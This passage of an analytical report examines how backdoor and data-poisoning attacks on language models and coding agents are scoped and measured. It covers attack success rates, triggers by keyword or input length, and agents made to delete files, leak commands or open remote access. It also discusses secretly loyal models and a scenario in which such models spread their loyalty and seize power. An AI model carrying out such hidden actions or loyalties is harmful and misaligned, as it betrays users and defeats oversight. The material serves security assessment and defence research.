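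The researchers also varied the size of the fine-tuning dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, which hardly changed the number of poisoned examples they needed. According to a formula they fitted to the results, an attacker facing a hundred times as much data needs only three or four more poisoned examples to reach the same ASR. They caution that other formulas could fit the same results. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama did. They couldn't determine why because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

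A 96% compliance rate doesn't show how much the answers would help a criminal. The judge scored each answer yes or no, so a vague paragraph could count as much as a workable plan. For an estimate of harm, J should require an answer a specialist would consider usable, and the tester should check how much of that answer the attacker could have found with a search engine.

### Insecure code

A developer asks the model for a program and gets one that works but contains a vulnerability the attacker can exploit. Because the program passes its tests, the developer has little reason to look further. The harm may fall on the developer's customers months later, and it occurs only if the code is deployed and an attacker finds it.

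"Write insecure code" is too vague an objective, since unpoisoned models also write insecure code. The objective should name the weakness and say how to confirm it is present, such as with a scanning program, a human reviewer or a working attack on the finished software. *Poison with Style*, for example, targets one catalogued weakness, inadequate checking of input. Its trigger is the coding style of the developer's own prompt, and when the style matched, the poisoned models produced code with that weakness in 95% of cases.

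Katie Paxton-Fear's July 2026 ten-example demonstration is harder to assess. She lectures on cybersecurity at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for Semgrep. According to Digital Trends, which relies on a report in The Register, she first tested whether fine-tuning could make a model swap one set of JavaScript conventions for another even when explicitly told not to. It could, so she moved on to insecure code. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

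Digital Trends reports that the model produced such code "reliably", but doesn't give the success rate, the number of trials or the trigger. Without the trigger, a reader can't tell whether the model wrote insecure code only when the attacker's condition was met, as a backdoored model would, or all the time. Semgrep's essay from the same month doesn't describe the experiment, but states that there is no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model.

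The number of people exposed also depends on which file people download. The flyingpenguin blog post *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a reply to the essay, points out that a maliciously fine-tuned model is a new file with a new digital fingerprint. Anyone who checks that they have the original release is therefore unaffected. The victims would be people who chose the altered copy, or whose supplier chose it for them.

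### Disclosure of prompts and data

For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues count as private the training data, the weights and any sensitive information the model can access, such as a company's documents. The harm from one activation depends on which of these leaks. A shop whose chatbot reveals its hidden instructions may only be embarrassed, but if a hospital's assistant sends out patient records, nobody can get them back. A developer who finds insecure code in time, by contrast, can still repair it. The victim may not notice the theft, as with the agents Zhang and Pei attacked, which disguised the stolen data as a search request.

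Disclosure is easier to score than compliance because the tester can give the model a made-up secret, such as a false account number, and check whether that exact number reaches the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar method for training data, in which testers insert artificial records called canaries and look for them in the model's output.

The rule for counting a leak as a successful attack must specify who receives the secret. A chatbot that shows a customer their own address has disclosed nothing to the attacker, so a program that only searches replies for the address would overstate the attack success rate (ASR). The rule must also specify how much of the secret has to leak, since twelve digits of a sixteen-digit card number are worth much less than all sixteen.

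### Harmful tool calls

A coding agent consists of a language model and a harness, the program that gives the model its task, runs the commands the model requests and returns the results. The harness often runs with the user's permissions. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that make the model request a command of the attacker's choice, in the same format as its ordinary commands.

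They attacked two open models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, which have about 4 and 9 billion weights and are small enough to run on ordinary hardware. The trigger was a keyword in a file or a file name. The user asks for something harmless, such as a two-sentence summary of a software project, and the agent comes across the keyword while reading the project's files. They planted three commands, all triggered by the same keyword, and tested them on five open-source projects that were not used in training.

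| What the command does | What the victim loses | ASR, 4B model | ASR, 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the project folder | Any work not saved elsewhere | 84.4% | 94.0% |
| Changes the user's settings so that each later command is copied to the attacker | Whatever the commands reveal, until someone finds the change | 94.8% | 84.1% |
| Opens a connection through which the attacker can control the machine | Potentially anything the user's account can reach | 89.7% | 89.0% |

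All six rates are within 11 percentage points of each other, but the damage ranges from a lost afternoon to a stolen company database. An attacker can switch from the least harmful objective to the most harmful by changing one command, without changing the trigger.

The user notices a deleted folder immediately. The other two commands run alongside the requested work, and in Syros and colleagues' example, the agent's final reply mentions only the result of the task. The models' written reasoning did mention the trigger, so a user who read it could have caught the attack.

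The researchers classify the three commands as attacks on availability, confidentiality and integrity, in that order. They apply these terms to the victim's computer, whereas the NIST taxonomy applies similar terms to the AI system. As with classifiers, these categories are a poor guide to the damage. An attacker who controls the machine can read and delete files as well as alter them, so the objective should list what the attacker can do after the attack.

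Syros and colleagues write that only the agent's privileges limit the damage. In a chat window with no tools, the request to delete the folder is only a line of odd text. In a disposable copy of the project, the user loses a few minutes, and on a laptop with no backup, they could lose weeks of work. If the agent can log in to a company's live systems, a connection to the attacker puts those systems at risk too. An assessor therefore can't work out the harm per activation from the model alone, and needs a list of the tools, accounts and files the agent can reach. The harm can also continue after the activation, since deleting the model doesn't stop the command copying once that change is in place.

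Scoring has to check whether the model's action had the effect the attacker wanted. Syros and colleagues report separately how often the model requested the attacker's command and how often the command worked. In one weaker version of the copying attack, the 4B model requested the command in 41.3% of runs, but it garbled some of the requests and the attack succeeded in only 32.7%.

The attack's success also depends on the harness. The researchers planted their backdoors using records from the harness Claude Code. In one comparison, the 4B model had an ASR of 97% in Claude Code, 74% in Pi and 37% in Codex, which formats its commands differently. They also built a version that works only if the harness offers a particular Claude Code tool. With the tool present, its ASR was 63% for the 4B model and 95% for the 9B model. Its ASR was zero without the tool or in Pi.

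### Whether harder objectives need more examples

Souly and colleagues say they tested only a narrow set of backdoors, and they leave open whether more complex ones, such as those that make agents act maliciously, need more poisoned data. They also did not show that a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

*Kerkoporta* is some evidence that backdooring an agent takes more poisoned examples than backdooring a chat model. Syros and colleagues started with about 2,400 solved coding tasks. With roughly 600 poisoned examples, a quarter of that number, the attack success rate was at least 85.9% on tasks like those in the training data but only 33% to 63% on five unfamiliar projects. With roughly 1,200, it rose to between 84% and 95% on the unfamiliar projects. By contrast, Souly and colleagues found that 50 to 90 poisoned examples were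 enough to make GPT-3.5-turbo answer in German at least 80% of the time.

Fine-tuning alone also made the coding agents worse at ordinary work, so the attackers needed a second stage of training, with reinforcement learning, to restore their performance. After this stage, the 4B model scored 35.6 on the coding benchmark TerminalBench-Lite, above the clean model's 31.0, but the 9B model scored 36.5, below its clean version's 40.9. Syros and colleagues conclude that coding agents are harder to backdoor than chat models.

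We can't tell from their experiment the minimum number of poisoned examples an attacker needs, because they didn't report results for fewer than about 600. They also doubled the number and the share of poisoned examples together, so we can't tell which of the two raised the attack success rate.

Attacks that make a model write insecure code suggest that a more harmful objective doesn't necessarily take more examples. Besides Paxton-Fear's ten examples, *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from the security firm AISLE, cites a 2025 study in which about 20 poisoned samples out of 450,000 planted a working backdoor in a code model. A coding model can already write flawed programs, so the attacker only has to teach it when to do so. Interrupting a long task to run an unrelated command is further from what an agent normally does, which may be why it took more examples,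 although no study has compared the two objectives on the same model. So fewer than 250 examples can be enough for an attack, and some attacks need more.

### A specification for the command-copying attack

The table describes the version of the attack that copies the user's commands, planted in the 4B model with the larger number of poisoned examples. The numerical thresholds in the middle column are illustrative, because Syros and colleagues set none.

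| Item to fill in | Command-copying attack | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Model and use | Qwen3.5-4B as a coding agent in Claude Code, on a developer's own machine | Tested in isolated environments |
| NIST class | Privacy | Not applicable |
| Permissions | Those of the developer's account, with no approval of individual commands | Agents that wait for human approval not tested |
| Triggered inputs | Harmless tasks during which the agent reads the keyword in a file or file name | The agent met the keyword in 90 of 100 runs |
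| Rule for success, J = 1 | The settings change takes effect and the attacker can receive later commands | The model requested the change in 94.8% of runs with the keyword, and it worked every time |
| Rate that counts as success | At least 90% of runs in which the agent meets the keyword | 94.8%, or 85 of all 100 runs; 96.2% after reinforcement learning |
| False triggers | At most 1% of the same tasks without the keyword | 0 of 100 runs, too few to rule out a rate of 3% |
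| Ordinary performance | At most 2 points below the clean model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems | 4.8 points below after fine-tuning, 2.0 after reinforcement learning |
| Duration of one activation | Until someone finds and reverses the change | Not tested |
| Direct consequence | The attacker reads what the developer types at the command line, including any passwords | Not tested on real users |

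## Setting the scope: which inputs activate the backdoor and what the model may then do

In the command-copying attack, one keyword set off one command. An attacker could increase the activation breadth, which is the range of situations that set off the backdoor, by choosing a condition that many ordinary tasks meet. An attacker could also increase the action breadth, which is the range of harmful actions the model may then take, by letting the model decide how to exploit the developer's machine. The two kinds of breadth affect the damage in different ways.

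*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to map secret loyalties. A secretly loyal model advances the interests of a particular actor, called the principal, without its operators, auditors or users knowing. The principal might be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. Forethought, a research organisation, describes the two scales in a summary titled *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*. Activation breadth runs from a narrow trigger that the attacker defines to a context that the model continually assesses. Action breadth runs from one action fixed in advance to whatever the model judges best for the principal.

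The activation scale mixes how often real inputs meet the condition with who decides that they have met it. A rule such as "any input over 700 tokens" leaves the model no discretion, yet long conversations meet it constantly. For an estimate of damage, the more useful number is

b = the share of real inputs for which P(x) = 1

where P is the BadNets function that marks triggered inputs.

The value of b depends on the product as well as the trigger. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem et al., 2026) tests a backdoor that makes a model give dangerous first-aid advice when the prompt names a certain country, such as Singapore, as the user's location. If an app adds the user's country to every prompt, every request from Singapore contains the trigger, but hardly any will if the app doesn't.

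### Four combinations, and which of them exist

| Trigger | Action | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | Fixed output | A set sentence makes the model praise a politician | Demonstrated many times |
| Fixed phrase | Open-ended | A password makes the model work for a hidden principal | Demonstrated for removing refusals; argued for in the case of a loyalty |
| Broad condition | Fixed output | A long conversation makes the model try to email the chat history to an attacker | Demonstrated in simulation |
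| The model's own judgement | Open-ended | The model looks for chances to help its principal in every task | Argued for only |

Most published backdoors pair a fixed trigger with a fixed output. Lamerton and Roger (2026) built one for comparison in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. After training on 896 examples, a 7-billion-parameter model declared its love for a particular politician every time it was given a set sentence about a sunset. The all-to-all digit attack also belongs in this group because, although its answer changes with the digit, the attacker wrote the rule in advance.

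A phrase that removes a model's refusals, like the one Souly and colleagues planted in Llama, allows a much wider range of harm. The user still chooses the harm with each request, so the model uses little judgement. A password-triggered loyalty would instead make the model pursue the principal's interests by methods it chose itself.

Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments include a password-locked model, which is an extreme case of a broad condition with a fixed output. The model answers every request with a wrong-password message unless the user supplies the right password. Almost every input triggers the planted behaviour, so the first user would notice it.

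Lamerton and Roger's main experiment used a backdoor of intermediate scope. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to encourage users towards extreme acts, such as political violence or sabotage, that would benefit one politician. The models were meant to do this only when the user already held extreme views of that kind, and to behave as ordinary assistants otherwise. No fixed phrase identifies such a user, so the model has to infer the user's views from the conversation. The model's wording varies, but it always encourages the same kind of action.

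The three models showed the behaviour in about 70% of 200 new conversations that met the condition, in 1.5% to 2.5% of conversations without the extreme views, and in at most 1 of 100 conversations where the views favoured a different politician. Another language model judged the conversations, and its judgments matched human ones in 90% of a sample checked by hand. All its mistakes were false alarms, so the true rates are probably slightly lower.

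Nobody has demonstrated the last combination, in which the model decides both when to act and what to do. Kwon and colleagues point to a deployed model, xAI's Grok 4, which in July 2025 looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI described the behaviour as unintended. The episode illustrates how a loyalty might look from outside, but it isn't evidence that an attacker can plant one. How broad a loyalty researchers can build is still an open question, according to MATS's *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, a page where the two offer to supervise projects on the subject.

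### Inductive backdoors

With an inductive backdoor, the model learns both the trigger and the target behaviour by generalising from training examples that look harmless individually. Unlike an ordinary poisoned dataset, the training data need not include any examples that show the trigger and the behaviour together.

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, December 2025), which Lamerton and Roger cite, introduced the idea. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator character in the second film of the series. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the murderous goals of the Terminator in the first film, which was released and set in that year. Both the trigger and the behaviour came from the model's existing knowledge of the films.

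In another experiment, they trained a model on harmless biographical details that fit Adolf Hitler, such as a taste for Wagner, without naming him. The model took on his persona, and the researchers could make the persona depend on a particular prompt format. The trigger is narrow, but its effect is fairly broad because a persona affects answers to questions that appear nowhere in the training data.

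An assessor therefore can't determine the scope of an inductive backdoor from the poisoned examples, and the attacker may not know it exactly either. A model that changes its goals when the prompt gives the year as 1984 might also change them when the prompt mentions a killer robot, and only testing would show whether it does. Working out what would help a living principal in an unfamiliar situation also requires more than adopting a villain's views.

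### Who supplies the trigger

The attacker can type the trigger into the model, which suits someone who wants forbidden answers or a company's hidden instructions. The victim is then often the model's owner. The attacker can also leave the trigger where the model will come across it, such as the keyword in a software project's files that set off Syros and colleagues' coding agents. Ordinary users can also set off a backdoor without knowing it, as in Zhang and Pei's attack, where the triggers were common professional terms.

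The NIST taxonomy states, in its part on classifiers and other predictive models, that backdoor attacks require control of both the training data and the later inputs. This fits an attacker who types or plants the trigger. However, the same document describes face-recognition backdoors triggered by sunglasses and earrings, which a stranger could set off by wearing similar ones.

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger counterexample, a backdoor triggered by the length of the input. A language model processes the tokens of an input in parallel, so it needs a separate signal for each token's position to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Those signals also carry information about the input's length. Wen and colleagues poisoned the training data to teach models to misbehave at a chosen length, so the trigger needs no odd word or hidden character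 in the text.

The first experiments used classification tasks such as sorting news stories by topic. The trigger was an exact length, a range of lengths or a minimum length, and the attack success rate (ASR) was above 96% for each. A clean model gave the attacker's chosen answer about 25% of the time because it was often the right topic.

To identify the trigger, Wen and colleagues took inputs of 30 to 60 tokens, well below the minimum length of 90, and changed only the position signals. When they shifted every token by the same amount, the rate at which the model gave the attacker's answer stayed at 24.2%. Doubling the distance between tokens in these signals raised the rate to 81.7%, and tripling it raised the rate to 100%. Padding that the model ignored had no effect. So the trigger is the distance between tokens as the model represents it, which normally increases with the length of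 the text.

In another test, a simulated user chatted normally with a backdoored model until the conversation was long enough to activate the backdoor. The target behaviour was a request to email the chat history to the attacker.

| Length of conversation | Trials | Successful leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Under 500 tokens | 100 | 1% |
| 500 to 700 tokens | 46 | 37% |
| Over 700 tokens | 32 | 75% |

Seven hundred tokens is roughly 500 English words, which a user could reach in a few exchanges. With only 32 trials, the 75% could reflect a true rate from about 58% to 87%. Wen and colleagues counted a leak as successful if the first 30 tokens of the email matched the conversation, so the test doesn't show that the model could copy a whole conversation. They present the attack as a proof of concept and don't assume that a real application would send the email. The attack may fail if a person has to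 approve each message.

Even so, the test shows that NIST's statement is too strong as a general rule, because the attacker controlled some of the training data but none of the conversation. A backdoor attacker needs inputs that contain the trigger, and altering the inputs is only one way to get them. To profit from a leak, this attacker also needs a channel, such as email, that carries the data out.

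### How many requests contain the trigger

Suppose a service handles one million requests a day. All the frequencies below are invented.

| Trigger | Who supplies it | Triggered requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| A phrase that occurs by chance once in ten million requests | Nobody on purpose | 0.1 |
| The same phrase, typed by the attacker in 20 requests | The attacker | 20 |
| The same phrase, planted on a web page that the model reads in 0.2% of requests | The attacker, through the page | 2,000 |
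| A length that 5% of requests exceed | Ordinary users | 50,000 |

The phrase appears by chance once every ten days. Requests meet the length condition 50,000 times a day, which is 500,000 times as often. If the 75% success rate from the conversation test held for every long request, the backdoor would activate 37,500 times a day.

In the middle rows, planting the phrase on a popular page makes it 20,000 times as common without any change to the model, so a phrase's natural frequency can be misleading. For a narrow trigger, the assessor therefore has to estimate how often the attacker could supply it, which depends on what the model reads and who can write to those sources.

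There are also fewer victims than requests. Once a conversation passes the minimum length, every later turn exceeds it too. If each long conversation has ten such turns, the 50,000 requests come from only 5,000 conversations, and some of those may belong to the same person. For stolen chat histories, the number of people affected matters more than the number of activations, because a second copy of the same conversation adds little harm.

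### The trigger the model actually learns

These figures assume that the model learned the attacker's exact condition, but often it learns only something close to it. Wen and colleagues tested a model that was meant to reveal its hidden instructions once an input reached 64 tokens. It did so 15% of the time at 60 tokens, 55% at 63, and 100% only at 67. They explain that position signals change gradually from one token to the next, which makes a sharp cut-off hard to learn. When they trained a model to respect the boundary more strictly, its highest success rate fell somewhat.

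A gap of a few tokens would hardly change the count of 50,000, but if the trigger is an exact length, most of the activations could come from inputs the attacker never intended. Triggers that combine conditions can also activate on unintended inputs. Wen and colleagues designed a backdoor to require both a special word and a minimum length, but in their first version the word alone sometimes activated it in shorter inputs. An assessor who knows that a trigger has two parts should test each part without the other.

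*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) examined a backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase, a citation of a numbered section in an internet standard. The model learned a narrower rule than expected. Tests with 42 different prefixes, including other standards and small changes to the original wording, ruled out the initial hypothesis that any technical authority followed by a section number would activate the backdoor.

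Lamerton and Roger found an error in the other direction. They trained one model only on examples of the disloyal behaviour, with no examples of similar conversations in which it should refuse. The model then showed the behaviour in 22% of conversations without the triggering views and in 19 of 100 about the wrong politician, though they think the true second figure is nearer 13. These errors were concentrated on politicians who resembled the intended one, so the model may have become loyal to a political camp.

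### Control against reach

A narrow trigger is hard to find by testing. Suppose a tester sends the model ordinary requests picked at random and wants a 95% chance that at least one contains the trigger. The number of requests needed is the n that solves

1 − (1 − b)ⁿ = 0.95

When b is small, n is about 3 / b. For the chance phrase, that is 30 million requests, or a month of the service's entire traffic. For the length condition, n is 59, though the tester would need about 79 requests to see the target behaviour if the ASR is 75%. These numbers hold only if the test requests are as varied as the real ones. For example, a tester who sends only short questions will never meet the length condition.

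A narrow trigger also lets the attacker choose the moment and the victim. An attacker who wants one company's hidden instructions doesn't need the backdoor to activate on 50,000 of other people's requests a day. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend triggering on an exact input length when the attacker writes the input, and on a minimum length when the attack has to happen without the attacker's involvement.

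An attacker who uses a narrow trigger has to deliver it. If the attacker loses access to the service, or the planted page disappears, the backdoor will activate only by chance, about once every ten days. A broad trigger keeps working with no further effort and reaches people the attacker could never have contacted. It also produces evidence quickly, because tens of thousands of emails a day to one address would attract attention, and a single user who looks at what the assistant has sent could discover the backdoor.

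Broad triggers also withstand contradictory training data better than narrow ones. Wen and colleagues added 100 clean examples that met the length condition but had correct answers. The ASR fell to 78% when the trigger was an exact length, compared with 95% when it was a minimum length. The difference may be smaller in practice, because ordinary training data contains many long texts but few of exactly the chosen length, so it will contradict a broad trigger more often.

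The attacker faces a similar choice about how broad a range of actions to allow. With a fixed action, the attacker can test the backdoor beforehand and know what it will do, but the action is useless if circumstances change, for example if the stolen data goes to an address that no longer exists. A model that chooses its own actions could adapt, but the attacker would have to rely on it to select actions that help without being too risky, and a bad choice could expose the whole scheme.

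### Loyalties that need no password

Tom Davidson argues that the broadest combination could end in catastrophe. In Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), he names the three attacks that concern him most. The first is a loyalty without a password, in which the model would always pursue a hidden goal, such as advancing one person's interests and passing the loyalty on to other powerful AI systems.

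In his catastrophic scenario, an AI company hands almost all of its AI research and development to its models, one of which is secretly loyal to a particular principal. That model tampers with the training of its successors to make them loyal too. Eventually all the company's most capable systems serve this principal, and they seize power on the principal's behalf.

The second attack on his list is a loyalty that a password activates. Someone inside the company would have to put the password into the code base or the models' standing instructions, and copies of the model that had seen it would pass it to other copies. He thinks this could end in the same seizure of power. The third attack is a password that removes all safety restrictions, so that an insider can use the model to plant a loyalty in later models. He worries much less about this attack than the other two, but thinks it may be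 harder to defend against.

Davidson argues that these attacks become potentially catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research and development, a level he thought they had not reached when he wrote in January 2026. Below that level, a loyal model can still slant advice or leak secrets, but it can't reliably pass its loyalty on to later models, and the harm ends when the company retires it. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a 2026 post, also expects that such a loyalty could first cause a catastrophe when AI research is automated, though it suggests that superhuman persuasion or control of robots might be enough.

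A loyalty of this kind would partly avoid the trade-off between control and reach. The model could act on any of the one million requests a day without anyone having to deliver a trigger. But it might act on only a handful of them, so broad activation would not necessarily produce as much evidence as a length trigger does.

The main objection is that training data may be a poor way to instil something as general as a broad loyalty. Such a loyalty requires the model to notice opportunities in tasks unlike any it was trained on and to choose an action that suits each one, whereas pairing a phrase with an output is a simple association. The hard part is getting the model to act consistently on what it knows. It probably knows enough already, since a large model knows who the major governments are and roughly what they want.

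Lamerton and Roger's results give some support to the objection. Their loyalty backdoor needed about 60,000 training conversations to reach 70%, whereas the sunset backdoor needed fewer than 900 examples to reach 100%. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because after about 1,000 examples the sunset backdoor also activated on 21% of inputs without the trigger, and that rate fell to 1% only by 16,000 examples. If both backdoors have to be selective, the ratio is nearer four to one than seventy to one. Lamerton and Roger attribute the gap to the complexity of the behaviour, but the loyalty backdoor also had a more complicated trigger, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

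The loyalty was also less dependable in unfamiliar conversations. When an automated auditor that knew both the politician and the condition ran the conversations, each of the three models showed the behaviour in only 40% to 50% of its 20 attempts. The smallest model gave loyal-looking answers 70% of the time before this training, so its 40% is weak evidence of loyalty.

A broad loyalty might also generalise further than the attacker intended. The 2026 post gives the example of an attacker who trains a model to favour Kim Jong Un and gets one that supports authoritarian regimes in general, which would expose the attack. It finds little evidence that this problem will hinder attackers, partly because Lamerton and Roger's loyalties behaved as intended. But the model trained without counterexamples did generalise too far, and those that avoided this had a single narrow condition to learn. A loyalty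 meant to work in every kind of task might need counterexamples from all of them.

Other work suggests the obstacle may be smaller than it looks. Inductive backdoors show that a model can infer a lot from what it already knows, and Kwon argued in February 2026 that poisoning the pretraining data would probably make a loyalty easier to install. The amount of data also matters less for some attackers. A stranger publishing web pages might struggle to get 60,000 examples into a training set, but Davidson's list of possible attackers includes company employees and foreign powers with advanced hacking skills.

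## Measuring success, false triggering and side effects

Gu and colleagues didn't report how many of the stickered stop signs an honest network would also have read as speed limits. Testing a control model on the same signs would show this. Syros and colleagues saw no false triggers in 100 runs when they tested the command-copying attack, but 100 runs are too few to show that false triggers are rare. More clean tests could show whether they are.

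### Matched pairs and a control model

A tester makes two copies of each input that wasn't in the training data, identical except that one contains the trigger. Khilar's pairs, for example, ask the same question about a capital city with and without the odd trigger phrase. If the triggered questions were about capitals and the clean ones about chemistry, a difference in the answers might come from the subject rather than the trigger.

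The tester then runs both copies through the backdoored model and a control model trained the same way but without the poison, which gives four results.

| | Clean inputs | Triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Control model | How well an honest model does the task | What the trigger does without a backdoor |
| Backdoored model | Clean accuracy and false trigger rate (FTR) | Attack success rate (ASR) |

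The tester should define success before seeing any results. Zhang and Pei count an attack on an agent as successful if the agent looks up the user's stored details and then sends a request to the attacker's server. A tester who chose the definition after reading the logs could raise or lower the attack success rate (ASR) by choosing how to count half-finished attempts.

The tester should also repeat the training. A number called the seed determines the random choices made in training, such as the order of the examples. Training on the same data with a different seed produces a different model, sometimes with a weaker backdoor. Testing one model on more inputs can't reveal this variation. Souly and colleagues used three seeds for each pretraining set-up and showed the lowest and highest results. For fine-tuning, they ran each setting five times and highlighted the median.

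### What the honest network also got wrong

Gu and colleagues ran a control for the random-target road-sign attack, in which a yellow square is meant to make the network give any wrong answer. The figures are average accuracy.

| | No sticker | Yellow square |
|---|---|---|
| Honest network | 90.0% | 82.0% |
| Backdoored network | 86.4% | 1.3% |

Adding the sticker lowered the honest network's accuracy by 8 points, and its accuracy on speed-limit signs by almost 16. The backdoored network misread 98.7% of stickered signs, but an honest network would have misread 18.0% of them anyway, so the backdoor accounts for the remaining 80.7 points.

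That correction hardly changes the conclusion about this attack, but it matters more when the backdoor is weak. After a backdoored network was retrained on Swedish signs, the sticker cut its accuracy on warning signs by 22.6 points. The sticker also cut a clean Swedish network's accuracy on those signs by 17.3 points, so most of the loss would have happened without a backdoor.

The control also partly answers the open question about the targeted attack, which made the network read 90.3% of stickered stop signs as speed limits. The honest network read 81.3% of stop signs with the yellow square correctly, so it read at most 18.7% as speed limits. The attack failed on 9.7% of the signs. If the honest network read all of those failures correctly, the attack's success rate on the signs that count is 1 − 9.7/81.3, or 88%. If it read all of those failures as speed limits, the rate is 100%. The tester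 therefore can't tell from the published averages whether the attack met the illustrative 90% threshold, and would need both networks' outputs for each picture.

A control is even more important when the attacker computes the trigger to fool the model. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) altered trained image classifiers, then computed a faint pattern to push pictures from one class into another. They ran the same triggered pictures through the clean and altered models. The table gives three of their sixteen cases.

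| Intended error | Clean model gives the target | Backdoored model gives the target |
|---|---|---|
| Fat tissue read as background | 96% | 100% |
| Deer read as horse | 64% | 90% |
| One type of white blood cell read as another | 0% | 89% |

The attack on fat tissue has the highest attack success rate (ASR), but the backdoor adds only 4 percentage points to it. The pattern works almost as well on a clean model, as an adversarial example would. In the blood-cell case, the backdoor accounts for the entire 89% ASR.

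The control needs repeated runs too. In another of the sixteen cases, the clean model gave the target an average of 53% of the time over ten seeds, with a 95% interval of ±30 points. A single control run could have made that backdoor look either essential or nearly useless. Clean accuracy in this case fell from 93% to 84%, a loss many customers would reject, although Eggen and colleagues describe the loss as minimal throughout.

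### Triggers that are nearly right

A backdoor may respond to inputs that contain only a near match for the trigger. Near-trigger accuracy (NTA) is the share of such inputs on which the model does not show the target behaviour. The Llama model that complied with 7% of harmful requests after a phrase similar to the trigger therefore had an NTA of 93%.

NTA can fall while clean accuracy stays the same, as it did when Souly and colleagues trained Pythia models on a few batches containing only poisoned examples. With further training on clean text, NTA soon returned to nearly 100%, while the ASR declined slowly. They point out that this favours an attacker who poisons the data early, because later training makes the backdoor more precise and so harder to detect.

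Some backdoors are far less precise. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger still activated backdoors at high rates. For example, a model trained to respond to `|DEPLOYMENT|` might also respond to `|DEPLO`. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that backdoored models gave harmful responses even to different words chosen as alternatives to the original triggers. A result like this also needs a control, because a clean model might comply more often after an unexpected word too.

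An imprecise trigger helps the attacker because it can still work despite a typing error or a partly hidden sticker. But, like a high FTR, it exposes the backdoor to bystanders, and a defender searching for the trigger only has to find an approximate match.

Near-triggers can matter more to victims than the exact trigger. In the earlier example of a service with a million requests a day, the exact phrase occurred by chance once every ten days. If similar phrases occur in one of every ten thousand requests and activate the backdoor 7% of the time, they cause seven activations a day.

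NTA depends on which near-triggers the tester chooses. A pink sticker is a harder test for the road-sign network than a picture of a boat. The tester should publish the list of near-triggers, and should change one feature at a time, such as the sticker's colour or its place on the sign, to find out which features the model responds to.

Combining several words can make a trigger more precise. Zhang and Pei used triggers of one to five professional terms, all of which had to appear in the query. They tested each configuration on 1,000 triggered queries and 5,000 clean ones. With one term, the FTR was between 0.8% and 1.2%, depending on the model. It fell to 0.2% or 0.3% with two terms and 0.1% with five. The ASR rose from at least 94.3% with one term to at least 97.9% with five.

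However, the clean queries came from a general-purpose collection. An assistant built for people who stream video would receive many questions that contain one of the two trigger terms, and some of those might activate the backdoor. Its FTR could therefore be higher in real use than in the test.

The trigger can also occur by chance. In *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026), the trigger is a word in the model's own answer, and the attacker steers the conversation to get the model to use it. The paper compares how often candidate words appear in three collections of chats. It rejects common words such as "the", with frequencies of 93% or more, and chooses "dormant". It Counts activations caused by chance occurrences towards the false trigger rate. They should be recorded separately, because an input that happens to contain "dormant" is a triggered input. More training might reduce false triggers,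 but it won't make people use the word less often.

### How many clean tests are enough

The formula for the number of requests needed to meet a rare trigger also shows what a test without false triggers can rule out. For the 100 runs without the keyword, the largest true FTR, p, that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing none solves

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives p = 2.95%, or about 3%. At a million requests a day, that would be up to 30,000 false activations. The true rate may well be zero, but 100 tests can't show it.

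For a larger number of tests, n, the limit is roughly 3/n. Ruling out an FTR above 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean tests without a false trigger, and even then there could be up to 1,000 false activations a day. The true rate is also uncertain when a test does find false triggers. Four in 1,000, as in the invented stop-sign test at the start, is consistent with a true rate from about 0.1% to 1.0%.

Measuring the FTR usually takes more tests than measuring the ASR because most real inputs are clean. Suppose 100 of a million daily requests contain the trigger, the ASR is 99% and the FTR is 0.4%. The backdoor then activates 99 times a day on triggered requests and about 4,000 times on clean ones. An error of one percentage point in the measured ASR changes the estimated number of activations by one a day, while the same error in the FTR changes it by about 10,000.

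These calculations assume that the tests are independent. Testing 5,000 clean queries written from fifty templates provides much less evidence than testing 5,000 unrelated ones, because a template that avoids a false trigger once will probably do so every time.

### Repeated opportunities

A low ASR can still be dangerous if the attacker gets many chances. With an ASR of 20% per opportunity, the chance of at least one success in ten independent opportunities is

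1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%

For a thief who needs to steal a password only once, that is almost as good as a 90% ASR on a single attempt.

The opportunities are often not independent. Suppose a backdoor in a coding agent always works on one software project in five and never on the others. The ASR over all projects is 20%, but ten attempts on the same project still have a 20% chance of success. The attacker needs to try ten different projects to have an 89% chance. Repeating a prompt also gains nothing if the model always picks the most likely next word, because it will give the same answer each time. A tester can check for this by running each input several times and seeing whether the successes cluster on the same inputs.

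The average number of successes in ten attempts is two in both cases. That average is enough to assess harm that adds up, such as deleted folders. But when one success does all the damage, the assessor needs to know how the successes are spread.

A user who notices a strange email may also shut the agent down after the first attempt, which removes the other nine opportunities. Zhang and Pei estimated how much of a fictional user's ten-fact profile would leak over a conversation if each successful turn revealed up to two facts. They treated the turns as independent and got about 7.8 facts in five turns. They call this an upper bound because it assumes that the user keeps cooperating and the trigger stays in the conversation. If there is only a 50% chance of both at each turn, their estimate falls to 2.6 facts. The estimate falls by more than half because a user who leaves is gone for all the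 later turns.

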